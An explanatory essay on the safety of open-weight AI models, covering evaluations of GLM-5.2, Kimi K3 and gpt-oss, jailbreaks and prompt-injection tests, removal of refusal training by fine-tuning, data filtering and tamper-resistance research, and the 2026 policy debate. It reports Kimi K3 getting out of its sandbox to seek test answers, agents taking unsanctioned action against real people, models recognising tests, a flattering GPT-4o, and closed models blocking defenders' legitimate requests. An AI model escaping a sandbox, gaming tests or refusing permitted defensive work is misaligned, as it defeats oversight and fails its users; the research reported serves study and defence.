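SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology useful for both research and weapons, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of the benchmarks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, adds that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields.

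GLM-5.2 did refuse most of the 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that CAISI gave it, each of which had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on the model. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks from ExploitBench, although each task asked it to build a working attack and could run to 300 turns. None of the tasks openly stated a malicious purpose. CAISI concluded that the safeguards respond to how a request is phrased and do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks.

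This probably explains most of the apparent conflict between the two evaluations. A model that has learned to refuse requests that sound criminal will do well on a list of such requests and badly on technical tasks. Criminals can leave out their reasons, so the technical tasks are a better test of whether the safeguards would stop them. Refusing such tasks also hinders the people who protect software, because they need to do much of the same work.

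The difference between countries was clearer in biology. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI graded the answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy. The test therefore measures the models' safeguards, not how much they would help someone make a weapon, since a detailed answer could be wrong and even a correct one might not be useful.

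Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model before its weights were public, so they presumably used a version hosted by Moonshot or a partner. Moonshot could have added filters to a hosted version, so the lack of filters on downloaded models does not by itself explain why the attacks weren't blocked.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused the UK AISI's short cyber tasks, mainly those that involved reverse engineering. The refusals were too inconsistent to matter, and AISI got past them with little effort. It reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

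Delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights doesn't seem to have led to strong safeguards either. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An independent evaluator should repeat this comparison, since Anthropic was testing its own models alongside a competitor's.

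These comparisons also mix the effects of refusal training and filters. A hosted Claude model has both, while a downloaded GLM model has only the training. CAISI deliberately made the same choice, testing each model in the form people would normally use. This is the right way to find out what a criminal could do with each product, but it may make Z.ai's refusal training look worse by comparison than it is. Testing Claude without its filters would show how much of the difference comes from training.

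CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusal training intact. Anyone with the weights can remove much of that training, so a determined attacker could get at least as much help from the model as CAISI measured.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. For example, a message might tell an assistant sorting its owner's email to forward confidential files to a stranger. CAISI planted such attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, the model withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. Unlike refusal training, this kind of robustness is useful to the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it.

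US evaluations of earlier Chinese models focused more on whether they were catching up with US models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than the best US ones. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the US leaders. It also observed that more Chinese companies were producing models close to the country's best. Such evaluations can quickly go out of date. By the following summer, the strongest open-weight model had changed from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 in a month, and GLM-5.3 overtook K3 on cyber tasks a few weeks later.

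### Kimi K3 and the sandbox

In August 2026, Kimi K3 got past the limits of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test, apparently to look for answers. Some press accounts say AISI ran the test, while others name Frontier Security, a US firm. Frontier Security is more likely, because Colville wrote that an American start-up had observed K3's behaviour, but its role is unconfirmed.

An incident at AISI itself may have added to the confusion. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI did not name Kimi K3 in its short summary of the incident. No confirmed evidence connects the two events, and attributing the more serious one to Moonshot's model without better evidence would be unfair.

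It is also unconfirmed whether the testers accidentally left K3's sandbox open to the internet. If they did, K3 acted much like the Z.ai and Xiaomi agents that used existing network access to search for answers. If the sandbox was secure, K3 must have found and exploited a flaw in it, which would be more impressive and more dangerous. A setup error seems more likely. Colville knew about the K3 case and still wrote that no outside evaluator had produced evidence of a Chinese agent breaking through a properly secured sandbox.

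The behaviour could cause harm even if the sandbox was faulty, because many people who download K3 will have less experience of isolating agents than a security firm, and some will leave similar gaps. Moonshot could warn them, but it cannot see what their copies are doing. Neo Research also found that models can recognise when someone is testing them, so laboratory tests may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

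## What happens to safeguards when weights are released

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards in its weights, and users can try to train those away. Researchers are looking for safeguards that would survive such training. So far they have had the most success keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

### One dangerous request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone with a little laboratory training asks a hosted model how to make a virus spread more easily. Even if he finds a jailbreak that gets past the filters and the refusal training, the company has a record of the conversation. It can compare the record with his earlier attempts, close his account, report him, and change the filters so the jailbreak stops working for everyone.

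According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts in 2026 after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

If the same man downloads an open-weight model, his question goes straight to it. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, as Alibaba has done with Qwen3Guard. This helps an honest business prevent accidents, but the man can leave the filter off.

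Refusal training is the safeguard that remains after a model's weights are released, but people can undo it cheaply. Users don't have to do this themselves, since others have already published altered copies. CBS News searched Hugging Face for one term used for versions that no longer refuse and found more than 8,000 models. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for people who lack the skill to do so.

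The developer may later publish a safer version, but he can keep using the old one.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Check every exchange | Absent, or easy to switch off |
| Logs and monitoring | Let the developer look for patterns of misuse | None that the developer can read |
| Account bans | Cut off known abusers | No account to ban |
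| Later fixes | Reach all users at once | Reach only the users who install them |
| Refusal training | Backed up by the other safeguards | Users can train it away |
| Missing knowledge | Users can supply it in the prompt | Users can supply it in the prompt or train it in |

The difference between released and hosted models is smaller when a company lets customers fine-tune its hosted model, because fine-tuning can also weaken that model's refusals. But the company can still inspect customers' training examples and withdraw the service.

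Users can also remove safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite 2023 research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records might therefore make it less safe without noticing.

Releasing weights can also affect the safeguards of closed models. Attackers may be able to study an open-weight model for weaknesses that a similar closed model shares, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These weaknesses would be harder to find on the closed model, whose developer can monitor attackers' attempts.

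### Why nobody can recall a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released that August. It soon had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could remove the model from Hugging Face, but that wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

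A model is a set of files, so a copy works as well as the original and people can share it offline. Removing a model from the main download sites would make it harder for casual users to find, but it would do little to stop someone from using a copy they had saved because they expected the removal.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but publication can't be undone. This matters because a model's known abilities can grow after release, as people find better ways to train it, connect it to new tools, or let it work on a problem for longer. A safety test on the day of release covers only the methods the testers knew about and could afford.

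### Who can run a very large model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common chip in data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold the weights. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce that to 18. Retraining the model takes more memory than running it, because the chips also have to store the changes calculated for the weights.

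Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes expertise and an amount of computing power that few people have.

This is a reasonable conclusion about who can retrain such a model, but many more people can use one. They can pay a fee per request to a company that already runs it. That company could filter and log requests as the developer would, but it may choose not to, and a customer it turns away can try another company. People can also rent chips by the hour and load any version of the model, including one that somebody else has altered. The cloud company would know that a customer was using its machines and have a record of the payment, but it normally wouldn't read the customer's conversations with the model.

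The need for hardware to run large models makes misuse more expensive and leaves a trail that the police could follow. It offers much less protection against misuse of smaller models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some of these already run on personal devices. If smaller models keep improving, a home computer may eventually be able to do what now takes a rack of chips.

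### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A little more training can undo refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Developers filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material and an attacker would have to teach it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough tests of this idea. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and the others on data with most of the text related to biological threats removed.

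The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on expert-labelled examples, then classified the rest. The strictest version skipped this second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

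The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions are harmless and serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer 46% of the time, so a model can beat chance without knowing the biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge and common sense were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

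To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models further on scientific papers about the forbidden subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the rival methods.

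Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be a bigger obstacle. They say the public question sets and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect. That could stop a lone attacker, but probably not a government with its own weapons scientists. Nobody has yet measured how much of this material an attacker would need.

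#### When the user supplies the missing information

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. A model trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the abstract, rather than having to rely on what it already knew. An attacker could supply the missing information from a folder of papers or a web search.

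O'Brien and colleagues respond that someone who can find the papers could also read them without the model, so the model would add little. This is true when an abstract states the answer. But a novice may need help deciding which papers matter, understanding them and combining their methods, and a model could help with all of this. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers in their own field, so a model with no background in biology may also use the papers less effectively than a model with one. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would provide strong evidence of how much protection filtering gives.

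The researchers had more success when they combined filtering with "circuit breaking", a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of selected subjects. The resulting model resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. But every defence failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text. They also trained models on false biology, but found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone.

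#### Does filtering work on larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak even by 2025 standards. They handled only text, and the researchers hadn't trained them to hold a conversation or use tools. A larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless ones.

Later research on whether filtering works in larger models is fairly encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins, and larger models tended to lose more of this ability, but they got no worse at predicting other proteins.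 Rathi and Radford, whose work *DETER* (2026) discusses, found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents also works better as models grow. *DETER* explores whether developers could use the dangerous text during training to make the model harder to retrain, instead of discarding it. The models in these studies are still far smaller than those with trillions of parameters.

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material out of the model's training data and cut the amount of text from several biological datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general capabilities but was trained on the full amount of biological text. The two models did about equally well on biology.

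The two studies may not conflict. Facts usually appear in more than one document, so a model trained on half of the biology texts can still learn most of the biology. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject, including many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues say the success of filtering may depend on such details, which developers seldom publish.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

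Knowledge of how scientists altered a particular virus comes from a fairly small number of documents. Most language model users never need it, so a developer can remove it and still have a good product. The loss mainly affects legitimate researchers, such as those who develop vaccines. A company with a hosted model could give trusted researchers access to a separate database of the missing documents, and researchers using an open-weight model could add the documents themselves.

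Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. Suppose a program crashes when someone types a name that is too long. To fix it, a programmer has to find where the program stores the name, understand why it fails, and test it with more long names. An attacker does almost the same things to take control of the program. Removing every document that teaches these skills from the training data would leave a model that was bad at programming, while removing only texts about attacks would leave it with most of the skills it needs to work out an attack.

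Wallace and colleagues provide some evidence that hacking depends heavily on general ability. When they tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, most of its failures had little to do with computer security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers want to correct these faults for their ordinary customers, and doing so would also make the model better at hacking.

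Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this explanation. The company removed cybersecurity data, but the model kept most of its measured hacking ability. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

Filtering training data is also a poor way to control a model's general tendencies. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, but no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. If so, filtering would do little to stop an agent from ignoring its operator's limits. It is mainly useful against misuse that depends on rare knowledge.

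Developers might get around the overlap by training a model so that its dangerous abilities sit in a separate part, which they remove before release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only at small scale. Thinking Machines, a US developer, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is also studying whether it can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

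### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during the main training run, which is expensive to repeat, so many researchers have tried to protect finished models. One approach adds an extra round of training in which the developer simulates an attack. The developer trains a temporary copy of the model on harmful material, measures how quickly the dangerous behaviour returns, and adjusts the original to make the same attack less effective. It repeats this process many times. Other methods, known as "unlearning", try to make the model forget a subject or disrupt the way it processes that subject.

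These methods have usually performed better in their developers' own tests than in independent ones. Developers often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked such models, the best defences lasted for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Some methods lasted longer but damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency.

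More recent tests have produced similar results. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, continued attack left the defended model more harmful than it was at release.

The defences probably fail because they hide the knowledge without removing it. Training after the main run tends to make fairly shallow changes, so an attacker only has to reverse them. If the knowledge is filtered out of the training data, there is much less for an attacker to recover.

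Part of the problem is how researchers test the defences. If they stop an attack after a fixed number of steps, a defence that merely slows the attacker down can look like one that works, though a real attacker has no reason to stop there. *TamperBench* (2026) also shows that researchers use different attacks and measures of success, which makes their claims hard to compare. The paper tests 21 open-weight models against nine attacks and publishes its tools so that others can test new defences in the same way.

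A defence that only slows attackers down might still be worth having, since many people would give up. But it has to stop everyone with the skill to break it, because any one of them could share the result. The same is true of filtering. If one well-funded group restored the missing biology and published the new weights, other people could download them without knowing how the group had done it.

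Developers could also try to keep control with encryption or special hardware, for example by making a model run only on approved chips or only with a key that the developer holds. Casper and colleagues describe a method in which the model works on encrypted inputs, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A model that needs the developer's permission to run is not really open-weight, so these methods would mostly be useful as a stage before full release.

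### Testing the most dangerous version before release

A developer that can't prevent people from modifying its model can still find out what they might achieve. To do this, it makes the most dangerous version it can, tests it privately, and uses the results to decide whether to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained an open-weight model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and it could stay about as capable as before. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking, using the same training system as for OpenAI's own reasoning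 models. They never released either version.

The team compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and three open-weight Chinese models, namely DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The team used o3 to assess absolute danger, because OpenAI had already judged it to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help with making a known biological threat. The team used the open-weight models to assess marginal risk, the harm the release would add to what people could already do.

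The extra training made a large difference on some biology tests. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the normal version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the level the researchers had set for human experts. Testing only for refusals would not have revealed this ability. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it scored one point higher.

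The modified gpt-oss was generally slightly better at biology than the other open-weight models. In tests that the non-profit SecureBio helped to run, it scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web access. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor web access, at least one other open-weight model was usually about as good.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones that professionals might solve. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded on any of five simulated networks without hints.

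According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either area. The study contributed to the company's decision to release the weights.

### How far such a test can be trusted

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it used a much stronger attack than most developers report. When comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models, the researchers did not retrain the Chinese models to be dangerous, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

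The estimate of the absolute danger could also be too low. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. A failed test attack does not show that other people using other methods would also fail.

Marginal risk is also an incomplete guide when many companies release models one after another. If each new model is 5% more capable than the last, every release looks like a small step, but after ten of them the best open-weight model is 63% more capable than at the start. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

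The gpt-oss study predicted that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. The strongest Chinese models of 2026 are far better at hacking than the models it tested, so its reassuring result for gpt-oss is very weak evidence that their weights are safe to release. A developer that repeated the study today with one of these models might well find that it shouldn't publish the weights.

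### Who uses these methods

Researchers increasingly agree that developers should test modified versions of their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step before release. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights, and developers to retest whenever they make a major change to a model's training or tools.

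Developers had reported few safeguards for openly released models by late 2025. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of that year and looked for five kinds of safeguard, including selecting training data for safety, training against tampering, and testing modified versions. Six of the ten reports described some data selection. None mentioned training against tampering, and only gpt-oss came with tests of a modified version.

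Three of the ten families came from large Chinese developers. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had one to three sentences about selecting safe data and nothing about the other four safeguards. The reports on DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. Most of the US companies did little better, and Google's report on Gemma 3 covered safeguards as briefly as Alibaba's. A developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it.

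The US developer Thinking Machines published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, but planned to test a smaller version before releasing that one's weights, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company says it carries out robust safety testing and releases models in stages.

Among Chinese developers, Moonshot has come closest to using data filtering against a catastrophic risk, although it applied the method to hacking, where it is likely to work least well. No Chinese developer appears to have published a test like the one in which OpenAI deliberately made its model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Z.ai would be the obvious developer to publish the first, since its staff helped write the recommendation and it has not yet published GLM-5.4's weights.

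## The arguments for and against open release

A worst-case test shows what skilled attackers could get a model to do, but not how much harm its release would add, because attackers may already have other tools that work nearly as well and defenders may be able to stop the attacks. Much of the debate about open release is about the size of that added harm and who should have to prove it.

### The marginal-risk framework

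In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other sensible baseline. They adapted the method from computer security, where analysts describe who might attack and how before they judge the danger.

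The analysis has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding a flaw in a program is a different task from writing malware. The second and third steps are to describe the harm such attackers already do without open-weight models, and the existing defences. The fourth is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. The fifth is to consider what new defences people could build in response, perhaps using the same models. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the result and how uncertain they are.

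Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target public figures or people they know |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People have long used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images of women |
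| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use by early 2024 | Several real incidents; users can fine-tune a model on a particular person |
| New defences | Models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems | Stopping the spread of the models is generally not feasible; cracking down on versions made for this purpose is |
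| Assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses marginal risk, which is the risk that open-weight models add beyond existing technology. It rates that risk as low for finding software flaws and considerable for faked images, so its framework doesn't automatically favour open release. The paper also applies the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may not be wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open-weight models had made anything more dangerous. In biology, for example, open-weight models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet.

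The result for software flaws is now out of date. It depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, but GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself. The method still works, but somebody has to repeat the analysis for each generation of models.

The framework also has gaps that better data wouldn't fill. Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, so it barely covers loss of control. They acknowledge that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and that it offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk therefore wouldn't settle whether to release a model.

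### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 criminal groups attack hospital networks. Without a new open-weight model, each group has a 2% chance per year of succeeding, and each successful attack does $50 million of damage. The expected harm is 100 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year.

A developer then releases a model that raises each group's chance to 5% a year. After six months, defenders have adapted and the chance falls back to 2%. The average over the year is 3.5%, so the expected harm is $175 million and the marginal risk is $75 million.

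More generally, suppose N groups can use the model, the release raises their yearly chance of success from p₀ to p₁, defenders need T months to catch up (up to 12), and each success does harm H. Then:

marginal risk in the first year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (T / 12) × H

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Harm without release | Harm with release | Marginal risk |
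|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $175m | $75m |
| Only 10 of the 100 groups can run the model | $100m | $107.5m | $7.5m |
| Other tools already give every group a 4% chance | $200m | $225m | $25m |
| Defenders catch up in one month | $100m | $112.5m | $12.5m |
| Defenders need the whole year | $100m | $250m | $150m |

When attackers already have good tools, the marginal risk falls to a third of the original figure, but the total harm rises. Someone who looked only at marginal risk would therefore worry less when the danger was greater.

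A release can also reduce harm in the long run. Suppose defenders use the same model to repair so much old software that each group's chance falls to 1% after six months, instead of returning to 2%. The expected harm is then $150 million in the first year and $50 million in the second. The total is $200 million, the same as for two years without the release, and from the third year on the release saves $50 million a year. But these savings don't count in favor of release if defenders could have made the same repairs with a closed model.

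The numbers might be quite different for a biological weapon. In a hypothetical case, only five groups are capable of an attack, each group's yearly chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, and a successful attack kills a million people. If defences take more than a year to catch up, expected deaths rise from 500 to 5,000 a year. Having few capable attackers is therefore not very reassuring when a single success would be so terrible. The estimate also depends almost entirely on two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to measure well.

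### The early case for restraint

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made one of the first detailed arguments against open-sourcing some models. They accepted that open source had been very good for software and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. But they expected that some near-future models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially".

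Seger and colleagues mainly argued that the comparison between open models and open-source software is flawed. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, a programmer can often fix it and users can install the new version. Flaws in a model take longer to investigate, and the fixes are often complicated and hard to apply. People who have built products on an old copy may never switch to a better one. An attacker can remove the safeguards, train the model to do new harmful things, and study the weights for weaknesses. Seger and colleagues concluded that although openness usually helps defenders of ordinary software more than attackers, with AI it would increasingly help attackers more.

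They recommended that developers look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. They also thought a risk assessment should cover what people could do with a model after modifying it, and OpenAI later included this in its assessment of gpt-oss.

### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's response

The argument became much more public in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 unsettled Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration weighed action against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of stealing US research through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

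Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. PPC Land (2026) reports that 77 organisations signed within three days. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 had signed by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and a later signer, OpenAI. Google and Meta also signed.

The signatories, including Meta, argue that open-weight models make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They admit that the models carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they say the response should be to strengthen defenders and test models, and they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also want the government to give start-ups and researchers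 more computing power.

OpenAI's signature is a little surprising. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Warning about a technology is compatible with opposing a ban on it, but it is unclear what limits, if any, OpenAI would support.

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and he described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate US businesses.

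Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US has and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret. He therefore wants to restrict chip sales to China and stop large-scale distillation. To deal with misuse, he wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

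He also agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely.

The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, had already proposed something similar to Amodei's position on testing. The report rejects a simple choice between open and closed release and recommends several tiers of access, with full openness only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks.

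### Arguments for openness

#### Defenders need equally good tools

The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, because attackers will use AI with or without permission. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument. When the company tried to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models blocked its requests because the requests looked like attacks. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept its sensitive data inside the company.

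The best reply is that developers can give powerful models to defenders without releasing them to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its cyber models early to find and repair flaws, according to The Next Web. In the illustrative calculation, this early access would lower attackers' chances of success without first raising them.

Vetting has its own problems, though. A company may not know that it needs access until an intruder is already inside its network, and developers are unlikely to prioritize a small hospital in a poor country. Closed developers could partly fix this by approving more defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them. If they don't, the case for an open-weight alternative becomes much stronger.

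#### Outsiders can inspect the model

Anyone with the weights can study a model's internal processing, test it without filters and repeat an old experiment on the same version. Closed developers regularly retire their models, which makes some research impossible to reproduce. Publishing the weights also means a developer can't choose who evaluates its model. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 more fully than K3, for example, because K3's weights were not yet public.

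Seger and colleagues reply that a developer can give researchers and auditors deep access under controlled conditions. This would work for many purposes, but the developer would still choose who gets access unless the law specified it.

Inspection has limits even when the weights are public. Without the training data, researchers can't fully explain where a model's biases came from or tell whether it was trained on the test questions. Kapoor and colleagues, who are sympathetic to openness, point out that publishing weights lets people scrutinize a model but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

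#### Fewer companies would control AI

If most businesses depend on three or four closed models, one company's failure could affect all of them, and the company's private rules on acceptable answers would apply almost everywhere. Open weights let other developers change those rules and let customers switch suppliers.

A few companies dominate chips and cloud computing, which limits how widely open weights spread power. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models would change that dominance. Amodei's main worry is that a government could build a stronger model in secret, and publishing weights would not prevent that.

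Another, more basic objection is that the argument about concentration of power is strong for most uses of AI but weak for the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Spreading control over ordinary decisions makes it harder for anyone to abuse their power, but if many people can make a pandemic virus, safety depends on the least responsible of them.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. This prediction is hard to test because it concerns a whole economic system. Ball was more generous about K3 itself, and Uren quotes him as doubting that distillation could explain its performance.

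#### People jailbreak or steal closed models anyway

Even closed models' weights can leak. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. Seger and colleagues expected more leaks because weights are small files that are easy to pass on.

Jailbreaking a hosted model is usually less serious than publishing a model's weights, because the developer can still fix the jailbreak. Theft is closer to open release, but a spy agency that stole a model would probably keep it to itself. The result would be the same only if the thief published the weights.

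Open weights have also exposed weaknesses in closed models. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers didn't have.

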